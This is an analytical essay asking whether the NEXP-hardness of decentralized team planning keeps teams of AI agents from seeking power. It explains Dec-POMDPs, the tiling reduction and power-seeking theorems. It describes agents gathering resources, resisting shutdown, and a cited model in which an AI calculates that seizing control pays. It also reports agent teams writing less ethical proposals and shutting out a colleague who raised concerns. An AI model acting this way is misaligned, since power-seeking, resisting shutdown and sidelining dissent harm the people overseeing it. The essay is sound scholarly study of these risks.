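# Whether planning intractability protects against power-seeking by AI agent teams

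## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works toward a goal over many steps, such as sending messages, writing and running code, and buying things. Companies have begun to run several agents as a team, in which each agent has its own task and a partial view of events but all serve one objective. AI safety researchers have long worried that capable agents will seek power by gathering resources and access and resisting shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Researchers in the theory of computation have proved that finding the best possible plan for a team can, in the worst cases, take more computation than anyone could supply. Together, these ideas raise the hope that a team of AI agents that cannot find its best plan will also never arrive at a power-seeking one.

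*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of such team built from language models. In the software team, a project-manager agent received a requirements document, split the work into sub-tasks and assigned these as tickets. Coding agents worked in parallel on a shared codebase and could communicate only by asking one another for approval. In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed the agents on their contact lists, and one agent combined the results into a proposal for the client.

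A retailer run along those lines might have one agent that buys stock, another that sets prices and a third that rents computing capacity, with the owner scoring all three by the firm's profit. A bigger spending limit would help them, as would administrator access to the firm's accounts or spare copies of themselves on a server the owner cannot easily switch off. These would help about as much if the owner scored the agents by market share or customer satisfaction instead, which is why they count as power. But each agent sees different things, and a plan that needs all three can fail if one misjudges what the others are doing. Does the difficulty of planning together keep this team from seeking power?

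Current agents give some reason to answer yes. *CooperBench* (January 2026), a study of coding agents, reports a "curse of coordination" in which agents that cooperated did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. But teams that Shen and colleagues built from Claude Opus 4.1 outscored single agents on business goals. Their teams built from GPT-5-mini did much worse than single agents, partly because the model could not reliably send an email in the right format. The next model may not make such mistakes. The argument examined here has a firmer basis, a theorem about computation.

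### Policies, rewards and three models of decision

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) compares planning for one agent with planning for several. Its simplest model, the Markov decision process (MDP), describes a single agent that always sees the whole situation. An MDP consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), a number that scores the action against the goal.

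A policy specifies an action for every state and every time step. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon. "Optimal" refers only to this reward, so if the owner scores the retailer's agents by profit alone, the optimal policy may well be ruthless.

Real agents rarely see the whole situation. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only an observation that depends probabilistically on the hidden state. The pricing agent, for example, sees yesterday's sales but not the demand behind them. One observation usually isn't enough to identify the state, so the policy now has to map the whole history of observations to an action.

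The decentralized version, the Dec-POMDP, is the standard model of a team. Each member has its own actions and receives its own observations. What happens next and how much reward the team earns depend on all the members' actions. A joint policy consists of one policy per member, and each can use only what that member has observed. If the purchasing agent has seen a warning from a supplier and the pricing agent has not, the pricing agent's policy cannot use the warning.

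The number of joint policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. If two agents act for five steps, each with two possible observations and two possible actions per step, then each agent can have any of 62 observation histories (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). A policy must choose an action for every history, so there are 2⁶² individual policies and 2¹²⁴ joint ones, about 2 × 10³⁷. At ten steps, the number of joint policies has more than 1,200 digits.

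A problem can have a large number of candidate solutions without being hard to solve. An MDP also has exponentially many policies, but a textbook method finds the best one without listing them all, by working backwards from the last step. The difficulty depends on whether such a shortcut exists, which is a question for complexity theory.

### Polynomial time and the ladder of hardness

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and theorists use it as a rough stand-in for "feasible". PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial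 amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP, which includes PSPACE, contains the problems for which one can guess a solution and check it in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, meaning that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class.

In all three models, the planning question is whether, given the model, a horizon and a target number K, there is a policy whose expected reward is at least K. The table gives the answers for horizons shorter than the number of states.

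| Model | Who acts | What each choice can depend on | Difficulty of exact planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one agent | the full state | P-complete |
| POMDP | one agent | its observations so far | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | two or more agents | each member's own observations so far | NEXP-complete |

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis established the two results for single agents in 1987. Bernstein and colleagues added the result for teams by encoding a tiling puzzle as a problem for two agents. A fast method for POMDPs remains conceivable, though unlikely, because nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. But no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the team problem, since P and NEXP provably differ. Bernstein and colleagues add that any algorithm for the team problem will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Allen (2009), in *Agent Interactions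 in Decentralized Environments*, a doctoral thesis on these models, calls them "fundamentally intractable".

The theorem concerns the worst case: no fast method solves every team problem, but a particular team may face an easy one. If every action earned the same reward, for example, any joint policy would be optimal. The theorem also concerns a central planner who has the complete model and writes everyone's instructions in advance. Planning is still hard because the members must later act separately, on different information. The theorem therefore applies to a developer who trains the whole team at once as much as to the agents.

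### Power and instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a leading formulation in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation combines two claims. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. The first can be true without the second. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

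Alexander Turner and colleagues put the idea into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their setting is the MDP, with one agent that sees everything. Power, informally, is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, whichever of them the agent's goal happens to favour. They measure the power of a state s by asking how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In Thorstad's presentation the formula is:

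Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward that the optimal policy collects from s onwards, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or enter a room where it can stay in either of two further states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, while the entrance to the room has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. For a very patient agent, shutdown is optimal only if it has the highest reward of the three states where the agent could stay,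 which has a probability of 1/3.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose one action leads to a set of states that contains a relabelled copy of the set a second action leads to, and the agent can reach these sets only through those actions. Then, across all the ways of shuffling rewards among states, the first action does at least as well as the second at least as often as the reverse. Shutdown leaves the agent only one option, so it tends to do worse than actions that leave more. Turner and colleagues also suggest that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but this is a conjecture, not a theorem, as Thorstad stresses.

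None of this is true by definition. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The action toward less power is optimal with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 for the other, so seeking power can be suboptimal. The most important point for the present argument is that both the definition of power and the theorem about who seeks it rely on the optimal policy.

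### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Finding the optimal joint policy for a team is intractable.
2. Teams of AI agents face that problem.
3. Predictions of power-seeking are predictions about optimal policies.
4. A team that misses the optimum also misses the power-seeking that goes with it.
5. So intractability protects people from power-seeking by teams of AI agents.

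Step 1 is a theorem if "intractable" refers to exact planning in the worst case. Dispute begins at step 2. A firm's agents can often share files, send messages and report to a coordinator, and the more their information overlaps, the more the team resembles a single agent, whose planning problem is lower on the ladder. The agents' tasks also have structure that the hardest cases lack. A critic who argues this way accepts the theorem but denies that it describes the teams people build.

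Step 3 fits the theorem of Turner and colleagues well, but it fits the wider literature less well. Bostrom's statement is about intelligent agents, not optimal ones. Joe Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), likewise concerns agents much more intelligent than people, which "would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans" if their objectives are problematic. According to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), the mathematics doesn't require optimality either, and the key property is that changing a goal parameter can redirect the outcome of a decision procedure.

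The inference is weakest at step 4. "Optimal policies tend to seek power" does not imply that suboptimal policies don't. A chess program that cannot compute perfect play still takes an undefended queen. There are two kinds of reply to this step. The first concerns whether the imperfect joint policies that learning methods actually produce avoid power or merely pursue it less well. The second concerns whether a resource-acquiring strategy might be easy to find even when the best plan is not.

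A defender of the argument can make a weaker version of step 4. If a theorem about optimal policies were the only reason to expect power-seeking, and no team could act optimally, then that reason would no longer apply. This version is sound, but it gives no reason to think that AI agent teams won't seek power. That question would remain open, to be settled by other arguments and by observing what the teams do.

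Step 5 also draws criticism, because a plan can be far from the best and still be very good. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a discussion of what AI systems beyond human level could do, says that complexity theory sets exact limits on any such system, but that these limits may be "quite vacuous" in practice because approximations and heuristics often perform very well with much less computation. A negative result would matter in practice only if it showed that a problem also lacks good approximate solutions, and theorists know much less about that.

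### Published relatives

The five steps are a reconstruction. Searches up to October 2026 found no published text that defends all of them, and the closest match reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) discusses hardness results for planning, including planning by several agents, alongside the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He concludes that intractability may leave human overseers unable to verify that an AI system has no incentive to take over.

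His model also shows that an AI could decide to seek power without solving the full planning problem. The AI compares just two options, seizing control at once or never doing so, and one line of algebra is enough to find which yields more reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% chance of shutdown per step and a takeover penalty equal to one step's reward, seizing control yields about 48 steps' worth of reward more than never doing so. The example doesn't show that power is easy to get, because Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which leaves out whatever planning the takeover itself would need.

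Other writers also argue that complexity theory limits or contains superintelligence, but do not focus on teams. Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, by a veteran of Facebook's AI research laboratory, proposes using intractable problems to build boxes "that no intelligence can escape". Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* goes further and, according to one endorsement, argues that a machine takeover is mathematically impossible. By contrast, *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, surveys such arguments and judges them highly unlikely to succeed.

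### Not optimal, not power-seeking, not dangerous

The theorem rules out a fast method that finds the optimal plan in every team problem. A particular team of AI agents may still act optimally, because its problem is easy or because it finds the best plan by chance. The theorem also does not show that such teams will not seek power, or that they are safe, though people who accept the argument easily move from the claim about optimality to these other two.

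Whether a team will seek power is a question about conduct. Thorstad uses the example of a bank robbery to show that an agent may decline power that would serve its goals. We also can't infer anything about an agent's conduct from its failure to find the best use of power. Its conduct depends on the habits and values it acquired in training, the opportunities it has, and how easily it can see the advantages of power.

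Whether a team seeks power does not settle whether it is safe. Thorstad distinguishes pursuing power as such from pursuing it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, and the claim that agents will do the latter is far stronger. The retailer's agents might apply for a larger credit line, which is a form of power-seeking, without harming anyone. A team can also do damage without seeking power at all. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that were better for business but less ethical than those of single agents. Human raters gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38, against 0.72 for single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly closed in the consultancy and in a hospital-treatment task but persisted in a news-recommendation task. With OpenAI's models, it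 appeared in only some scenarios.

Although these scores do not measure power-seeking, they are relevant to whether poor coordination makes a team safe, because the transcripts suggest that poor coordination partly caused them. Agents with narrow sub-tasks overlooked ethical constraints that a single agent took into account. When a colleague raised concerns by email, they ignored the message and left that colleague out of later emails.

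## What the theorems prove about planning for a team

Theorems prove only the first of the argument's five steps, that no fast method finds the best joint policy in every team problem. How much safety this provides depends on what makes those problems hard and on whether a team can avoid the difficulty by accepting a policy slightly worse than the best.

### The model in full

*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) illustrates the Dec-POMDP with a game in which two agents face two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other treasure. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right one. Listening carries a small penalty and sometimes gives the wrong answer. If either agent opens the door to the treasure, both receive the reward. If either opens the tiger's door, both are penalized, but less if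 they open it together. The agents cannot tell each other what they have heard.

For two agents, a Dec-POMDP consists of these parts:

- a finite set of states S, one of which is the starting state (the tiger is on the left or on the right, and chance decides which at the start);
- a set of actions for each agent, A₁ and A₂ (listen, open left, open right);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the chance that state s leads to s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂;
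- a set of observations for each agent, Ω₁ and Ω₂ (a growl from the left, a growl from the right);
- observation probabilities O(o₁, o₂ | a₁, a₂, s′), the chance that the first agent observes o₁ and the second o₂ once the actions have led to s′;
- a reward R(s, a₁, a₂), a single number that both agents share;
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

A policy δ₁ for the first agent assigns an action to every sequence of observations that agent might have received, and δ₂ does the same for the second. The value of the joint policy is the expected sum of rewards:

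V(δ₁, δ₂) = E[Σₜ R(sₜ, a₁ₜ, a₂ₜ)]

Here a₁ₜ and a₂ₜ are the actions that the two policies prescribe at step t. The planning question is whether any pair (δ₁, δ₂) has a value of at least the threshold K. Complexity theorists prefer yes-or-no questions like this one. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as answering it, because anyone who could compute that policy's value could compare it with K.

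Each agent's policy can use only that agent's own observations, so an agent that has heard two growls from the left must take the same action whether its partner has heard two from the left or two from the right.

### How fast the joint policies multiply

In the smallest interesting case, each agent has two actions and two possible observations. The first action comes before any observation, so there is one history to plan for at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, which makes 2^H − 1 histories over H steps. A deterministic policy picks one of the two actions for each history, so each agent has 2^(2^H − 1) policies. The last column of the table shows how long a computer would need to try every joint policy at a billion per second.

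| Steps | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 | 16 microseconds |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 × 10⁹ | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 146 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | about 10⁶¹⁶ | more than 10⁵⁹⁹ years |

The earlier figure of 2¹²⁴ joint policies for five steps is larger because in that case each agent also received an observation before its first action. Each additional step more than squares the number of policies per agent. This growth is doubly exponential because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories.

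A planner for a single agent can avoid listing an action for every history. If the agent sees the state, the planner works backwards from the last step. If the agent sees only part of the state, the planner can replace each history with a belief, which is the probability of each state given what the agent has observed, because histories that lead to the same belief at the same step call for the same action. The planner can also work through the histories one branch at a time and keep only the value of each finished branch, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

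Neither method works for a team. The value of the first agent opening the right door depends on what the second agent is about to do. That depends on what the second agent has heard, which the first agent doesn't know, and on the second agent's policy, which the planner is still choosing. So the planner cannot choose the best action for each history separately. A belief about the tiger is also no longer an adequate summary of an agent's history. Seuken and Zilberstein attribute the jump in difficulty to there probably being no compact way to represent a team's policies, which forces the agents to remember everything they have observed.

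All this explains only why the known shortcuts fail, but the proof also rules out any new one.

### The proof

Bernstein and colleagues use a reduction. They take a puzzle already known to be among the hardest problems in NEXP and show how to quickly rewrite any instance of it as a team problem with the same answer. A fast method for team problems would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, but no fast method for the puzzle exists.

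The puzzle has a board n squares wide and n high, and a supply of tiles of several types. One rule lists which types may sit side by side, and another lists which may sit one above the other. The upper-left corner must hold a particular type. The question is whether any arrangement fills the board without breaking a rule.

The puzzle is so hard because its statement gives n in binary, which means the solution can be exponentially longer than the statement. For example, a board about a million squares wide (n = 2²⁰) has about a trillion squares, but its width takes only 21 binary digits to write.

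The puzzle becomes a team problem if the environment acts as a referee and runs a short game for two agents.

1. The referee picks two squares at random, by flipping a coin for each binary digit of their coordinates. For the board just described this takes 80 flips.
2. The first agent sees only the digits of the first square, and the second agent sees only those of the second.
3. Each agent names a type of tile for its own square.
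4. The referee makes whichever of four checks apply. If the two squares are the same, the agents must have named the same type. If the first square is the upper-left corner, the first agent must have named the prescribed type. If the first square is immediately to the left of the second, the rules must allow the two types side by side. If it is immediately above, the rules must allow them in that order vertically.
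5. The team receives a reward of 0 if its answers pass, and −1 if any check fails.

The threshold K is 0. No reward is positive and any failure earns a negative reward, so the team can reach an expected reward of 0 only if its answers pass for every pair of squares the referee might pick.

If the puzzle has a solution, both agents can memorize it beforehand and always pass by naming the tile it has on their square. Conversely, if a joint policy has an expected reward of 0, each agent's policy assigns a type to every square it might see, which gives a complete tiling of the board. The two tilings must agree on every square because the agents always pass the first check. They also always pass the other three, so this shared tiling has the right type in the corner and breaks no rule between neighbours. A joint policy with an expected reward of 0 therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a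 solution.

In a small example, the board has four squares and the types are black and white. Neighbours must differ and the upper-left corner must be black, so the chessboard pattern solves the puzzle. If the first agent follows this pattern but the second always answers "white", four of the 16 equally likely pairs of squares lead to a failure. In two of these pairs, both agents see the same black square, and in the other two, they name white for neighbouring squares. The expected reward is therefore −1/4.

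A referee who remembered both squares would need a separate state for every pair, about 10²⁴ of them on the large board, and the rewriting would no longer be quick. Bernstein and colleagues avoid this by having the state record only whether the squares are equal, whether the first is the corner, and whether they are neighbours, which is all the checks require. The referee can update these facts as each digit arrives and then forget the digit, much as a person can compare two long numbers column by column, so only the agents know which squares they saw. The number of states then grows only as a power of the number of digits in n.

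This makes team planning at least as hard as any problem in NEXP. Completeness also requires a proof that team planning is itself in NEXP. Seuken and Zilberstein give the steps: guess a joint policy and write it down, calculate the probability of each state after each possible sequence of observations, compute the expected reward, and compare it with K. Once the policies are fixed, no choices remain, so all of this takes at most exponential time.

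Real computers cannot guess, and trying every joint policy takes doubly exponential time. No one has proved that every method must take that long. In the journal version of their paper, written with Robert Givan, Bernstein and colleagues make the more careful claim that team planning takes longer than exponential time in the worst case if NEXP contains problems that no ordinary algorithm can solve in exponential time. Most theorists believe it does.

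### What one agent could do that two cannot

The source of the difficulty is clearer when a single agent plays the same game, seeing both squares and naming both tiles. Suppose the top left corner must be black, the only pair allowed side by side is black on the left and white on the right, and vertical neighbours must match. This puzzle has no solution on a board four squares wide, because the top row must begin with black and then white, and no tile can go to the right of a white one.

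The single agent passes anyway. If the referee asks about the first and second squares of the row, the agent answers black and white. If the referee asks about the second and third, the agent again answers black and white. The second square is white in one game and black in the other, but the referee can't detect this because it asks about only one pair per game. The agent can answer each question separately, so it never needs a complete tiling.

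Two separate agents have no such freedom. An agent that sees the second square doesn't know whether its partner sees the first, the second, the third or one far away, so its one answer must fit what its partner would say in each case. The same is true for the partner, and these constraints link each square to its neighbours across the whole board. Similarly, the retailer's purchasing agent must choose an order that suits every price the pricing agent might set, depending on which sales figures that agent received, and the pricing agent must choose prices with the same uncertainty about orders.

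In the journal version, Bernstein and colleagues show that planning remains NEXP-complete for two agents even if their combined observations always reveal the complete state. In 2000 they could prove this only for three or more agents. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on facts hidden from both agents, such as how the two squares relate in the original game, which only the referee knows.

The stronger proof needs a more elaborate game, because each fact the referee records must now be visible to at least one agent. If the referee worked out at the start that the squares were neighbours, an agent would learn this before naming a tile. So the agents name their tiles first and then repeat the digits of their squares, and the referee waits until then to determine how the squares relate. To prevent false reports, the referee saves one digit of each agent's square at the beginning and penalises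 the agent for repeating that digit wrongly. Only the agent's partner can see which digit the referee saved, so the agent can be certain of avoiding the penalty only by repeating every digit correctly.

If the same two agents could pool their observations at every step, they would face an ordinary MDP, which is solvable in polynomial time. Dividing the information between them is enough to raise the problem's complexity from P to NEXP.

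The comparison with one agent also raises a problem for the argument, because planning for a single agent with a partial view is probably intractable too. If intractable planning protected people from power-seeking, it would probably protect them from lone agents as well as from teams. For teams, intractability is certain, since the proof doesn't depend on an unproven gap between P and PSPACE, and planning takes much more computing time in the worst case. But neither difference obviously determines whether an agent seeks power.

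### Conditions and endless tasks

The theorem applies to any team of two or more. Adding members cannot make the general problem easier, because a planner must also handle cases where the extra members have nothing to do.

According to Bernstein and colleagues, the hardness result holds even when the horizon is not shorter than the number of states, so it covers long tasks. Only the upper bound on the problem's difficulty requires that condition. A horizon of a million steps, like the width of the board, takes very few digits to write, but the policies for so long a task could be too large to write down even in exponential time. The hardness result also applies to short tasks, since the tiling game on a trillion squares lasts only about 80 steps.

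The "size" of a team problem here means the length of the tables that define it, which have an entry for every state. A situation with 30 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. At that size, even the polynomial-time methods for a single agent who sees everything can be too slow to run in full, so the line between P and NEXP is only a rough guide to what is feasible.

The result is stronger for infinite-horizon tasks, which have no final step. Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that planning for one partially informed agent in such tasks is undecidable under several definitions of the best policy, so no algorithm can always answer the threshold question correctly, however long it runs. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the corresponding team problem is also undecidable, because a single agent is a special case of a team.

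The undecidability result, apparently the argument's strongest support, depends on requiring an exact solution. If later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, everything after the first 459 steps is worth less than 1% of the largest total the team could ever earn. A planner that can accept an error of that size can ignore the later steps and treat the task as finite. Solving the 459-step problem is then a finite computation, though the policy counts show that doing it by brute force is hopeless.

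### Settling for an approximate plan

A business doesn't need the best possible plan, so anyone defending the argument must also address near-optimal plans. The tiling proof helps surprisingly little with this.

On the board with a trillion squares, two squares picked at random are almost never equal or adjacent, and the first is almost never the corner, so each of the four checks applies with a probability of about one in a trillion or less. Two agents that name tiles at random therefore have an expected reward no lower than about −4 × 10⁻¹², and no policy can score above 0. Every joint policy for this game is nearly optimal, even though finding the optimal one is as hard as any problem in NEXP.

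The construction does show that no fast method can guarantee an estimate of the team's smallest possible loss to within a factor of a million, where the loss is the amount by which the expected reward falls below 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the smallest loss is 0, so the estimate must also be 0. If the puzzle has no solution, the smallest loss is above 0, and so is the estimate. A fast method for estimating the loss would therefore also solve tiling puzzles quickly, which is impossible. But this result concerns ratios, and an owner will not care about losing a trillionth of a point, even though it is infinitely many times larger than a loss of 0.

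The more useful guarantee is a bound on the absolute error. An ε-approximation is a joint policy whose expected reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the best. Whether ε is small depends on the range of possible rewards, because multiplying every reward by a thousand also multiplies the error by a thousand. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) addresses approximation using the multi-prover interactive protocol, a tool from complexity theory.

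In such a protocol, a verifier with limited computing time must decide whether a statement is true by questioning two or more provers, which have unlimited computing power but cannot communicate during the questioning. A detective who interviews two suspects in separate rooms relies on the same principle, since suspects who cannot hear each other's answers find it hard to keep a false story consistent. By 1991 theorists had proved that these protocols can decide every problem in NEXP, while protocols with a single prover can decide only those in PSPACE. Adding a second prover therefore raises the level of difficulty from PSPACE to NEXP, just as adding a second partially informed agent does, and Bernstein and colleagues draw this connection in their paper.

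If the statement is true, the provers can convince the verifier almost every time, and if it is false they almost never can, whatever they say. If the provers are a team that earns 1 for convincing the verifier and 0 otherwise, their best joint policy is therefore worth either nearly 1 or nearly 0. A method that estimated this value to within 0.4 would settle whether the statement is true. In the tiling game, the gap between success and failure could be smaller than a trillionth, too small for such an estimate to detect. Turning the protocol into a Dec-POMDP takes care, because the verifier has to remember its questions and the table of states has little room for them, the same obstacle that arose with the tiles.

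Rabinovich and colleagues conclude that some complexity bounds on coordination "cannot be lowered even when approximation techniques are applied". Goldman, who co-wrote that paper, and Zilberstein restate the result more specifically in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents*. They write that even approximating the optimal plan in advance "remains NEXP", including for teams whose pooled observations reveal the state. The Rabinovich paper is a two-page conference paper, but later work on team planning regularly cites it for the claim that ε-approximations are intractable.

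*From AGI to ASI* called limits from complexity theory potentially vacuous because good approximations often take little compute. For team planning, a defender of the intractability argument can best reply that no fast method is guaranteed to find a near-optimal solution to every problem. The approximate methods that Bernstein and colleagues knew of could guarantee at best that no small change to the joint policy would improve it, so that policy could still be far from optimal.

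But the theorem concerns only methods that must work on every problem. A method that found an excellent plan for 99 team problems out of 100 and failed badly on the last would be consistent with it. Even a puzzle on the large tiling board can have a simple answer. For the chessboard pattern, each agent only has to add its two coordinates and name black if the sum is even. That one-line rule replaces a table with a trillion entries. The theorem depends on puzzles for which no such rule exists or nobody can find it quickly.

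A planner can sometimes confirm that a particular plan is close to the best. A team whose members saw everything could do at least as well as the real team, and a planner can compute what that all-seeing team would earn by treating it as a single agent in an MDP. If this upper bound is 100 and the retailer's agents have a plan worth 95, their plan is within 5 points of the optimum. The check fails when seeing everything would help the team a great deal. In a prover game, a team that could see every question might convince the verifier of a falsehood, so the bound could be near 1 even if the best real plan was worth almost nothing.

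The hardness result shows that every fast method falls well short on some team problems. Protection against power-seeking would require something closer to every fast method falling short on the problems where a team could gain power. The proofs don't specifically address those problems. Their hard cases come from tilings and interrogations, and nobody has shown that buying stock, setting prices and renting servers are hard in the same way.

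## Whether AI agent teams face the hardest version of the problem

The hardness theorem covers the whole class of problems that fit the Dec-POMDP model, which includes the one the retailer's three agents face but also many trivial ones. Step 2 of the argument therefore supports the conclusion only if real teams face problems close to the hard cases. That depends on how much information their members share and how their tasks affect one another.

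### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case result can hold even if only one problem of each size is very hard. Typical-case difficulty is an average, so it depends on how often each problem comes up, and there is no agreed list of the problems that teams face. In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein note that an "average" planning problem is often ill-defined and say that average difficulty is an open question.

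Allen tried to settle part of this question by experiment. Exact methods failed even on tiny test problems, which seemed to match the theory. In one problem, two agents share a broadcast channel. Packets arrive at random, each agent decides at every step whether to send one, and the team earns a reward only if exactly one agent sends. Exact methods could not plan more than four or five steps of this game.

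Allen generated 900 two-agent problems, each with four states and with two actions and two observations per agent, but with different transition probabilities and rewards. He tried to solve each one with an exact method that builds policies backwards from the last step and discards those that could never be best. Each run ended when the method had planned 100 steps or had to keep more than 1,200 candidate policies for one agent. He excluded 145 problems in which only one agent's actions mattered. The method stalled after three or four steps on 41% of the remaining 755, but it reached 100 steps on 38% and could apparently have continued indefinitely.

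Planning tends to be easier when one agent affects events and rewards much more than the other, a difference Allen calls the influence gap. When both agents had the same influence, 69% of the problems were in the hardest group and 15% in the easiest. When the gap was large, 4% were in the hardest group and 70% in the easiest.

Allen also found that problems in which neither agent can affect the other's situation were hard for this method more often than other problems, even though they belong to a theoretically easier class. Half of them had no influence gap, compared with 18% of the others. A problem's complexity class therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a particular method will do on it.

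These were random problems with four states and, like the broadcast channel, they bear little resemblance to a retailer's business. But they show that team problems are not usually hard, even when both agents matter. Allen suggests that earlier researchers had mostly been testing their methods on hard ones.

### Free messages and costly ones

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example of how much communication can matter. Two rescuers are looking for a victim who is behind one of two doors. Each receives a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The team earns 10 points if both enter the victim's door, loses 10 if both enter the other door, and loses 20 if they split up.

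A planner who saw both signals could earn 6 points on average. Without communication, the rescuers do best to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which earns 0 on average, because following the signals would earn −0.4. If the first rescuer can announce its signal in one short message and both follow it, they enter the right door together 80% of the time and average 6 points, the same as the planner.

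The value of the message depends on the penalty for miscoordination. If the penalty for splitting up is only 2 points, the rescuers can follow their own signals and earn 5.36, so a message adds 0.64. If each message reduced the score by 1 point, it would be worth sending in the original game but not in this version.

If all members of a team can immediately tell each other everything they observe, without penalty, they have the same history after every step. The planner can then choose a joint action for each history, as if a single agent controlled the whole team.

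If the agents' pooled observations reveal the state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which can be solved in polynomial time, though ten agents with ten actions each still have ten billion joint actions in every state. If the pooled observations don't reveal the state, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), for which exact planning is PSPACE-complete and so probably still intractable.

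This seems to conflict with *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004), which finds that adding communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged in the classes of problem it studies. The difference is that its messages can lower the team's score. Any problem for a team that cannot communicate can be given a message channel with a penalty per message larger than any benefit a message could bring. The best joint policy never uses the channel, so the problem is as hard as before. In the tiling game, for example, a penalty of 2 points per message would be enough, since the team can never lose more than 1 point by staying silent.

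Delays and limits on messages have a similar effect. A message that arrives after the task is over is useless, and so is a channel too narrow to carry what the other members need. A general planning method has to handle these extremes too, so the problem it solves is at least as hard as planning for a team that cannot communicate. But Goldman and Zilberstein's result doesn't show that planning is hard for a firm that gives its agents a cheap, fast channel, because that isn't one of the extreme cases.

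Communication therefore weakens step 2 without making planning easy. If the agents share all their information, a defender of the argument can usually still appeal to PSPACE-completeness. However, the team's planning problem then becomes a single-agent problem, which removes the reason to expect teams to be safer than single agents.

### Tasks that barely touch

Planning can also be easier when members share little information but their tasks hardly affect each other. Goldman and Zilberstein use the example of two Mars rovers that must meet as soon as possible. Each rover knows its own position but cannot see the other. Their tasks are linked only by the reward for meeting, because neither rover's moves change where the other can go (independent transitions) or what the other observes (independent observations).

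In this situation, a rover's past positions give no information about where the other rover is, so its best move depends only on its current position and the time. If each rover has four possible positions and the task lasts ten steps, its policy needs 40 entries, compared with about 1.4 million if it had to cover every sequence of positions.

This reduces the problem from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The policies are now short enough to write down, but with two actions per entry, each rover still has 2⁴⁰ of them, about a trillion, and nobody knows a fast method for solving every problem in NP. The proof also requires that the rovers' combined observations reveal the whole state. Goldman and Zilberstein leave open whether the problem is any easier than the general one when something else, such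 as the terrain, is hidden from both rovers.

The table shows how the difficulty changes with the way tasks are connected, according to Goldman and Zilberstein and to Allen and Zilberstein. In every row, the members' combined observations reveal the state.

| How the members' tasks are connected | Difficulty of exact planning |
|---|---|
| not at all | P-complete |
| only through a shared reward | NP-complete |
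| only through the reward for reaching a single joint goal, with every action equally costly | P-complete |
| through transitions and observations, while each member earns its own reward | NEXP-complete |
| only through which actions each member has available | NEXP-complete |

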